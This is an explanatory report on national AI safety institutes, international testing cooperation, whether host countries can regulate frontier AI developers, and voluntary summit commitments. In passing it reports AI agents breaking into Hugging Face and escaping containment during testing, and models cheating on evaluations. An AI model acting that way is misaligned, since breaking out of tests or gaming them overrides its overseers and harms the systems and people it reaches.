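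Small institutes can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. The British institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. A team in Seoul or Canberra could use such models to study dangers that first appeared in frontier models a few months earlier. It would learn about them too late to influence the first developer, but perhaps early enough to warn its own country's banks and power companies.

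A small institute can also draw on a larger one's work. In May 2026, Australia's institute agreed to work with Britain's on evaluation methods and to share research findings. Such an agreement avoids duplicated work, but Australia still depends on Britain's access to models, which depends on American consent.

### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes the work more exactly, since members compare ways of testing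 AI and try to agree on the best ones.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated evaluations, which use repeatable methods and score each answer without direct human judgement. Another language model often does the scoring, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable tasks, and keep settings and scoring comparable. The guidance also covers "capability elicitation", which means adjusting prompts and tools until a model performs as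 well as it can.

Shared methods would let one government use another's results. If Japan and Canada tested the same model with different prompts and token limits, neither could tell whether a gap between their scores came from the model or from the test. The guidance should make such gaps easier to explain, but it is voluntary and doesn't yet cover AI agents in depth. Members plan to work on agents next.

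The network does not entitle its members to access anyone's models. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to any organisation outside the United States, so none of the other nine members received it. The US government still takes part in the network's technical work, and NIST, the American standards agency, published the members' areas of agreement (*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*). The US government can evidently cooperate on testing methods while deciding for itself who may test the newest models.

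### Should an institute have legal powers?

The British debate about legal powers is older than the September dispute. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, questioned whether voluntary testing could be effective, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September 2026, after the break-in, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering statutory requirements.

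The government has preferred to keep the institute scientific. When a member of the Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would get binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described its task as rigorous research into the most serious risks. The Tony Blair Institute had already advised ministers to resist calls to turn it into a regulator and to make it an independent body at arm's length from government. The Oxford Internet Institute, two of whose researchers co-wrote that advice, lists staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as contributors to it. Those companies would have to obey any new regulator, so it is unsurprising that they prefer a scientific body, but they may still be right.

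The best argument for their view is that developers may tell a scientist more than they would tell an inspector. The British institute says its partners give it privileged access to their development methods. A company that could be fined for what testers found would probably have its lawyers review every document before sharing it. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has strong powers but, according to its critics, too few staff.

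Current tests are also a poor basis for a legal pass mark. The Mythos result depended on the token limit and the absence of defenders, and other models have cheated on tests. A developer that had to postpone a launch because of one such score would have good grounds to challenge it in court. In 2024 the institute itself declined to label any model "safe" or "unsafe".

These objections apply mainly to a power to block releases. A right to obtain models and information is easier to defend, because the testers wouldn't have to decide whether a model can be released. Parliament could require any developer that sells a frontier model in Britain to give the institute a copy a set number of weeks before launch, and to report afterwards which faults it had fixed. The institute would test the model and publish what it safely could. A minister or an existing regulator would decide whether to act. Parliament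 would also learn for the first time how often the institute's advice changes a model.

Such a law might have helped with Opus 5.5. The White House reportedly made a request rather than an order, and a British legal duty would have given Anthropic a reason to decline. The law would have helped little against a formal American export control, and not at all with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer to British customers.

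An institute with legal powers would also need closer supervision. Unreleased models are valuable to thieves and hostile states, and a developer forced to hand one over would want proof that the testers could protect it. The institute would have to account for accidents like those in its own cyber tests, and it could not make a parliamentary committee wait two months for a meeting.

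## Does hosting research conflict with regulating it?

A legal right to test unreleased models would give Britain more power over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, than over any other frontier developer. It would also give Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, a reason to put its next research team in another country. France has the same worry about Mistral, and Canada has it about Cohere.

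### Why the two might conflict, and why they might not

Hosting and regulating could get in each other's way through four mechanisms:

- Companies may invest elsewhere. A developer that expects delays or fines in one country can build its next laboratory or data centre in another.
- A government that relies on voluntary cooperation may hesitate to legislate. Ministers may fear that a law would end the goodwill that gives Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models.
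- Officials may defer to an industry they are proud of. If a minister has praised a national developer and given it public money, its failure will embarrass that minister.
- Both tasks need the same few experts. Someone who can test a frontier model for a regulator can usually earn more by building one.

People who doubt that hosting research conflicts with regulating it give three reasons. Legislators with researchers nearby can ask them which tests work and which risks are real, which should lead to better rules. Clear law may also attract investors, because companies can plan for duties they know about and customers may trust them more. And a host country can enforce orders against staff, servers and headquarters on its territory, which a foreign government can't do.

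### Venture investment after the GDPR

The best-known evidence that regulation drives investment away concerns the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. The three economists assumed that EU deals would have followed the American trend without the law, so they attributed the gap that opened after May to the GDPR. The number of EU deals per week fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. In later work, they found a steeper fall when the investor and the start-up were in different countries.

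A study of apps supports the same conclusion. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after GDPR took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half.

Economists disagree about how much of this the GDPR caused. Garrett Johnson's *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that a clean comparison group is hard to find because the law also covers foreign companies with European users. The true effect could therefore be larger than the estimate. It could also be smaller, because American venture investment rose by more than half in 2018, helped by a few enormous deals, and part of the gap may reflect that boom rather than a European slump. The 2018 study also covered only about four months after the law took effect, when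 investors knew least about how regulators would use it. European start-ups raised a record of about $100 billion in 2021, but American investment boomed that year too, so the totals don't show how much the GDPR affected investment.

Even if the estimates are right, they may not carry over to frontier AI. The GDPR applied to almost every company that handled personal data, including tiny start-ups with no lawyer. The strictest AI duties apply only to developers of the largest models, who can easily afford compliance staff. The study also measured investment in new companies, whereas a country hoping to host frontier research wants to know where a few large companies will put their laboratories. Those companies care a lot about electricity, chips and the supply of researchers, and a rule would have to be costly to outweigh these.

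The little direct evidence on AI is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced offices in Paris and Munich after the EU's AI Act became law in 2024, though offices like these do a lot of selling. When OpenAI hired three DeepMind researchers that year to start a European research team, it based them in Zurich, outside the EU, but they already worked there, which is enough to explain the choice. Mistral closed its record funding round in September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained its power to fine developers. The law clearly didn't deter Mistral's investors, though demand for a European supplier probably mattered more to them.

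Rules may also delay products. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU compared with the United States, and 7% in the United Kingdom. Smith blames regulatory friction, but a law on frontier AI can't explain the British 7%, because Britain doesn't have one. The difference of four percentage points is a rough guide to how many more releases are delayed or withheld because of the EU's additional rules, which include competition law as well as the AI Act. These figures concern where companies sell models, which may have little to do with where they do research.

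### Embryo research in Britain

People who think regulation can help a research sector often cite British embryology. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978, and in 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on the new science. Its 1984 report recommended that scientists be allowed to study human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from a new public authority. Parliament put this into law in 1990 and made unlicensed research a crime. The new authority, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, began issuing licences the next year.

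The research continued and became more ambitious. In 2001 Parliament widened the permitted purposes to include research on serious diseases. In 2016 the authority let Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London edit the genes of human embryos, the first such approval by a national regulator. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born through a licensed technique that uses a donor's egg to prevent inherited disease.

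Britain's law on embryo research probably saved the sector, though it didn't create it, since Britain was already a leader in the field before the law passed. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, and the bill failed only because it ran out of time. Scientists then set up a voluntary licensing body and campaigned for a statutory one. They wanted regulation because the likely alternative was a ban, which Germany adopted in 1990.

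AI developers have had no comparable reason to ask for a licence. Few have believed that a parliament would stop their work, although the incidents of 2026 may change that. They can also leave more easily than embryologists, who depend on public grants and on embryos that patients donate at nearby clinics, because an AI researcher can supervise a training run on another continent.

The 14-day limit was also easy to check, because an inspector can count days, and everyone involved knew in advance what it allowed. With a frontier model, nobody can say before training exactly what it will be able to do, and the amount of computation is only a rough guide. Embryo research was also slow and had little commercial value in the 1980s, so waiting several months for a licence harmed a laboratory less than it would harm a developer that releases a new model every few months. The British case therefore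 shows that a strict licence and strong research can coexist, but under conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks.

### National champions and scarce experts

France is the clearest case of a government defending a prized developer against regulation. In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiation over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for the models that other products build on. They preferred codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The French developer Mistral was then about seven months old, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who now advised it, was lobbying against the rules. Germany also had hopes for a developer of its own, Aleph Alpha.

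The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The final Act imposes binding duties but exempts open-weight models below the "systemic risk" threshold from some of them. Most EU members had no developer to protect, and the European Parliament insisted on rules. France might well have chosen differently if it had been legislating alone. Belonging to a larger rule-making body gives a country some protection against its own bias toward a national company.

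Experts are scarce, but hosting research adds to the supply of them as well as the demand. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says the AI Security Institute's work depends on its access to talent. Without DeepMind, the institute would have fewer experienced people in London to hire. The committee also wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, and that regulator would have to recruit many of the same people.

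Rule-makers can also draw on expertise from abroad. Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero in Montréal, was one of the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice. The EU benefited from his advice while Canada had no binding rules for developers. This weakens the argument that a country that hosts research will write better rules, since it can have world-class researchers without asking them to help write any.

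### Britain's postponed AI law

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to place "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for Parliament, the government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation and named no AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill the following year would turn the developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties.

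In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly because they worried it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies and partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported another delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. The February report is good evidence that hosting discouraged regulation. But relations with Washington and the copyright dispute also delayed the bill, and nobody outside government can tell which mattered most.

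Ministers also valued the access they already had. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan said he would consider compulsory testing before deployment if it became the right tool, according to ITPro's *Reports*, but he also called Britain's early access to models "really, really unique". A month later the institute lost some of that access at the US government's request. This happened even though Britain had kept its testing voluntary, which weakens the case for avoiding compulsory testing to protect access.

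On 12 October Narayan announced new measures, which he described to Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). The government would use frontier AI to strengthen its own cyber defences, create a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the changes to the bill would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. In his speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to Tech.eu, and asked developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

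Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She pointed out that even the reporting duty was still under consideration and might apply only to the hospitals and utilities that suffer an incident, not to the companies whose models cause it. Her description of the October plans was accurate, because the government had firmly decided only on changes to its own work.

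A week later the government went somewhat further by tabling an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. Commentators read it very differently. Smith argues that the developer of an AI model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier wherever it is based, and that officials could then inspect it, require tests and impose penalties. Miller, in *Cyber security*, complains that the clause lets the government gather information only when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When Chi Onwurah asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

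Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in broader rules, while Smith is worried about losing access to American models. Their readings are partly compatible, because a clause can cover many companies and still apply to few events. Until ministers write the secondary legislation, developers can't know what they will have to do. This uncertainty hurts a host country, because investors can't plan around an undefined duty.

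Members of the House of Lords proposed a "kill switch" that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government rejected it, arguing that Britain can't "simply turn AI off" and that other countries could still develop or misuse the systems, according to Mondaq (2026). A UK Parliament amendment list shows that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones also proposed a clause on inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Security Institute.

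The most far-reaching proposal is a private member's bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Such bills come from individual legislators and rarely become law without government support. Sobel's bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, would prohibit developing, deploying or operating "artificial superintelligence". Mondaq quotes a definition that depends on whether a system could seriously damage British security by displacing or circumventing human authorities. The bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system. DeepMind's research in London might fall under those restrictions, but the same work in California would not. The bill may have an effect like that of Powell's in the 1980s and make developers more willing to accept a milder law, though it has far less support in the Commons than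 Powell's had.

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of a legal right to test models. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* says the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services. The committee notes that most of the advanced developers are American or Chinese and beyond British jurisdiction. The power to pause training would therefore apply mainly to the developers that Britain has attracted.

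The government has so far chosen to spend money and ask for cooperation. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the industry association techUK, reports that the autumn Budget gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million and a new biosecurity programme £165 million. OpenAI and Anthropic will give that programme up to £200 million in model credits and access, which could exceed its public funding. The government therefore relies on contributions from two companies it plans to regulate. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, but he asked developers to be transparent rather than announcing a duty, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government has struggled to agree how far its rules should go.

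### Canada's change of course

Canada got much closer than Britain to a general AI law. In June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have put duties on "high-impact" AI systems. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems as well. Critics called the bill vague and said the government had consulted too few people in drafting it. The bill died in January 2025 when Parliament was suspended, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

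The bill's failure is weak evidence of a conflict, because no developer caused it by threatening to leave. The decision not to revive the bill is better evidence. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, the new AI minister, said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that its economy could benefit from AI.

The new policy combines Canadian-controlled computing power and companies, laws against specific harms, and coalitions on particular issues. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, defended it in an interview that the Council on Foreign Relations published on 23 November 2026. Lametti was justice minister when the government introduced the old bill, which he now describes as "edging more towards the European model". He says Canada doesn't want to rely on the large American cloud companies, and calls the gap in computing power between a few companies and every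 government "the real digital divide".

Lametti makes a reasonable case, though it is his job to defend his government's policy. A general law on a fast-changing technology may be out of date before it takes effect, and Canada's bill nearly was, since its drafters had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. A law against a specific harm, such as fraud with faked voices, can also pass faster because people agree on what it is for. But such laws mostly apply after someone has misused a model, and Canada has no law that requires tests before release.

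Critics of the government's June 2026 national strategy object that most of it is voluntary and that it puts nobody in charge of coordinating national security. The computing plans are also small next to private ones. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, while the federal government has committed C$2 billion to computing power. If Canada wants Canadian-controlled computing, it will pay more for less of it, and that money can't then help hospitals or small businesses adopt AI.

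Canada's investment in Cohere also creates a conflict of interest that Britain doesn't have with DeepMind. If a new law reduced Cohere's value by 10%, the government's C$1.6 billion stake would lose C$160 million on paper. The promises Cohere made in return for the investment bind only Cohere, and the models that worry safety researchers most come from other companies.

Canada could regulate frontier models with little harm to Cohere, whose models are probably below the threshold of 10^26 operations in South Korean and Californian law. A Canadian law with the same threshold would apply to the largest American models sold in Canada but not to Cohere's, at least until they grew. Britain can't avoid the conflict so easily, because any sensible threshold for frontier AI would include DeepMind. The main obstacle for Canada is the risk of retaliation from Washington, with which it is already in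 a trade war. That risk would be just as great if Cohere didn't exist.

### California legislated and kept its developers

California hosts OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI research, so it has more AI research to lose than any mid-sized country. In 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, answered that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so a company would gain nothing by moving away.

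Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, noting in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed Wiener's milder Senate Bill 53, the law on safety frameworks and incident reports, which also protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic had endorsed it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

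California's experience supports both sides of the argument. The industry's importance helped to defeat the stronger bill, but the weaker one, Senate Bill 53, drove nobody away. California can regulate with less risk of losing companies, though, because it has more AI researchers and investors than anywhere else, and a company that left would find it hard to replace them. London, Paris and Toronto have less to keep a developer from leaving. They could probably copy Senate Bill 53 without losing developers, but California's experience doesn't show what would happen under a stricter law.

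### Which rules threaten hosting

For a country that hosts AI research, the most important feature of a rule is what triggers it, as Wiener's answer to OpenAI suggests. If training inside the country triggers a duty, a developer can avoid it by training elsewhere. But if the trigger is selling to the country's residents, a laboratory faces the same duty in London as in San Francisco and can't avoid it by moving.

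| What triggers the rule | Example | How a developer could escape it | Threat to hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on local computers | A licence for large training runs | Train in another country | High for data centres, lower for laboratories |
| Research staff or headquarters in the country | A power to pause a local company's projects | Move the team or the project | High for laboratories |
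| Sale to local customers | Tests and incident reports for every model on the market | Leave the market | Low |
| Harm to local residents | Liability for damage | Leave the market | Low |
| Use by a local organisation | Staff checks on a hospital's AI tools | The developer has no duty to escape | Very low |

A country that required a licence for training within its borders would mostly lose data centres, because researchers can stay in London and run their models on machines in Texas. Regulating local research teams is a greater threat to the jobs and knowledge that a host wants. The British committee's proposal to pause high-risk training could have either effect, depending on whether it covers machines in Britain or companies based there.

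Rules on sale can still do some harm to a host. The GDPR also applied to foreign companies with European customers, but investment in European start-ups seems to have fallen anyway, probably because they had more European customers and fewer lawyers than their American rivals. If compliance with a frontier law cost $10 million a year, it would take 1% of the revenue that Mistral expects this year and 0.02% of the revenue of a developer with $50 billion. A high threshold or a lighter duty for smaller developers would reduce this disadvantage, but it would also reduce safety if a smaller developer built a dangerous model.

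A rule on sales can also cover what happens before the sale, as the EU's code does for testing and security. A mid-sized country could ask every seller how it contains its agents during testing, which is when several of the 2026 break-ins happened. Because the rule would apply wherever a seller's laboratory is, it would give no one a reason to move one.

This approach does not cover models that the developer never offers for sale in the country, including those a local laboratory uses only internally. Often only the host government and the parent company's government can act on such a model, and the host has to use a rule tied to location. Britain could limit the damage by keeping that rule narrow, for example by requiring developers to report dangerous incidents in British laboratories and letting a minister halt a project only in an emergency. Alphabet might accept that to keep DeepMind's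 researchers, many of whom would not want to leave London.

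## What have mid-sized countries achieved in international forums?

A government that hosts a laboratory may be able to stop a dangerous project there, but to stop the same work in California or Hangzhou it needs other governments to agree or the companies to make commitments. Mid-sized countries have organised most of the attempts to secure such agreements and commitments since 2023. They have held summits, steered a code of conduct through the G7, chaired treaty talks and paid for a scientific report. Almost all the resulting texts are voluntary.

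### How a country without a frontier developer can shape a text

The host of a summit chooses the guests and the topics, and its officials usually write the first draft. Guests can remove sentences they dislike, but they rarely have time to change the topics. Drafting early gives a country a more lasting advantage, because later negotiators like to reuse wording that governments have already accepted.

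In treaty talks and at the United Nations, the chair has considerable influence because they collect objections and decide which compromise to propose. Large powers often accept a chair from a smaller country because they would not accept one from a rival.

Money also helps. A country that pays for a secretariat keeps a process going between meetings, and one that pays for a scientific report gives later negotiators a common set of facts. Countries can also send engineers to technical standards bodies to settle details that ministers leave open, such as what a company has to record when it tests a model.

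None of these methods works on a government that refuses to sign.

### Four summits with four agendas

| Summit | Chaired by | Main results | Who stayed out of the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | Declaration on AI risks, plans for a scientific report | Neither the United States nor China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Company commitments, ministerial statement on severe risks | China |
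| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Neither the United States nor China |

Britain used the first AI safety summit to put catastrophic risk on the agenda. It invited China despite objections from some of its own politicians. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration.

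The Seoul summit was more specific. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* explains that in the ministerial statement, governments agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. These would define which capabilities, such as help with building biological weapons, make a model too dangerous to release without safeguards.

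They were supposed to have proposals ready for Paris. But France and India chose broader themes, including jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries, and the Paris statement set no thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed it. Britain refused, partly because it thought the text had too little on national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

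India then won the support of more than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, for a declaration that required little of them. Frontier developers also promised to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

The summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host can drop its predecessor's work, as France dropped the thresholds. Switzerland, which plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could take the thresholds up again.

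### Japan's code of conduct

Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima Process, named after the city where the leaders met that May. By 30 October the G7 had agreed on a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI systems. It lists eleven actions, including testing models before release, publishing their limitations and protecting their parameters from theft. Japan moved quickly enough to finish while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act.

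Japan also continued to promote the code after its presidency ended. In May 2024 it launched a group of supporters at the OECD. Forty-nine countries and regions, not including China, joined at the start. The OECD turned the code into a questionnaire, and about twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google and several Japanese companies, published their first answers in April 2025.

Nobody verifies these answers, and a company that sends none faces no penalty. But outsiders can see which companies have reported, and the Future of Life Institute counts reporting towards a company's grade. Japan has taken the same approach abroad as in its own AI Promotion Act, which relies on reputation and habit rather than fines.

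### Reports and research priorities

Governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific review of advanced AI, often compared to the UN climate panel's reports. In Seoul they agreed to support Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's founder, to lead the review, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Britain pays for the secretariat, which is part of its AI Security Institute. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in February 2026. Shorter updates appear between editions because the field changes too fast for a yearly report.

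The report summarises evidence without recommending policies, which makes it easier for rival governments to support. But the United States did not back the second edition. The report is most useful to countries that can't test frontier models themselves, because their officials can cite it instead of relying on developers' claims.

Shared evidence doesn't give those officials any power over developers. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a discussion of the second report at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026. An anonymous policy adviser said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development.

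Singapore brought researchers together instead of governments. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 experts from 11 countries, including employees of American developers and scientists from Chinese universities. Its good relations with both China and the United States made it a natural host. The Singapore Consensus, which the experts published the next month, sorts safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It commits nobody to fund or carry out this work, but Chinese and American scientists did agree on a list of problems at a time when their governments agreed on very little.

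Smaller countries led the United Nations negotiations that set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Sweden and Zambia facilitated the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, in which members promised to create both. Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on how they would work, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting terms in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, with no more than two from any one country. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States cast one of the two votes against.

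The panel is not allowed to cover military AI or tell governments what to do. The Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, ends with a summary by its chairs. Neither can impose duties on anyone, but the Dialogue has the advantage of giving every UN member a seat, including the many countries that no summit host invited.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

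The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 members, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. A Swiss official, Thomas Schneider, chaired the negotiations. The Council adopted the treaty in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Britain, Norway, Israel, the EU and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025.

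The treaty places duties on states, not directly on developers. Each state must ensure that its own public bodies use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, a state can apply the treaty's duties or take "other appropriate measures", a choice that made it easier for the United States to sign. The treaty exempts national security and sets no fines. Signing alone doesn't make its duties binding, and the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

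Schneider and his colleagues got the United States, which has the most frontier developers, to sign the treaty by making the duties on companies optional. A future American government could use the treaty to justify a law on those developers, but the treaty doesn't require one.

### Technical standards

Technical standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. The main international committee on AI standards, run jointly by ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. This standard describes how an organisation should manage AI, and companies can pay an auditor to certify that they follow it. World trade rules require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a standard can end up in the laws of countries that did not help write it.

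Each national standards body has one vote on the ISO and IEC committee, and American and Chinese experts both take part, but the countries that can afford to send experts to years of meetings do most of the drafting. Denmark's standards body runs the secretariat of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act. This gives Denmark a useful position, although the secretariat organises the drafts and meetings and doesn't decide what the standards say.

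Little of this attention has gone to frontier models so far. ISO/IEC 42001 covers any organisation that uses AI, and Europe has no official standard for general-purpose models. In July 2026, the network of testing institutes completed evaluation guidance that could become the basis for such a standard.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Of all these texts, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have had the most traceable effects. Britain and South Korea announced them at the Seoul summit with 16 companies. Under the commitments, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company should publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company will stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not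 keep its risks below the thresholds.

They also promised to give more detailed information to their home governments and to publicly explain any change in their approach. The text does not provide for an inspector or penalties.

Four more companies joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that had published a framework by December 2025. METR, a Californian research organisation that evaluates AI models, maintains the list.

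| Home of the companies | Signatories | Published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| Mid-sized countries | 6 | 3 | Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |

IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. China's AI Industry Alliance has its own safety commitment, which stresses legal compliance, transparency and control, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

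Mid-sized countries had less success with their own companies than with American ones. The French company Mistral missed the deadline for publishing a framework, even though the deadline was a summit hosted by France. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish one, and ranked it last of nine companies on safety.

The summit did not prompt all twelve frameworks. METR had proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one before Seoul. But more than half of the frameworks came out in 2025, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). This timing suggests that the February 2025 deadline had some effect. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began that August, gave companies another reason to publish.

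*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Aviation is a demanding comparison for such a young field, and the study graded documents rather than conduct. But many companies wrote only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, so an outsider couldn't tell whether they had kept their word.

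METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. So 12 of the 20 signatories had published no such conditions a year and a half after promising not to develop a model they couldn't make safe. Cohere's framework had no conditions for halting development or deployment, though the company's models are also less likely to need them.

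### From voluntary frameworks to law

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the frameworks became a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU. California's Senate Bill 53 requires companies' frameworks to set thresholds for catastrophic risk, much as the Seoul text did. Companies must also follow their frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's code of practice is more detailed, requiring signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached.

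Legislators also added duties that the Seoul text lacked, such as incident reporting. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027. The EU code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is.

Britain and South Korea helped spread the practice of publishing frameworks, which a few American organisations had invented, and legislators elsewhere then made it compulsory. Neither country has made it compulsory itself, but both benefit from the Californian law because their officials can read the frameworks that companies publish there.

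### The pledge to pause

The most demanding promise has fared worst. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all take rivals' models into account in this way. If each company measures its risk against the others', they can all lower their standards without any one of them appearing reckless.

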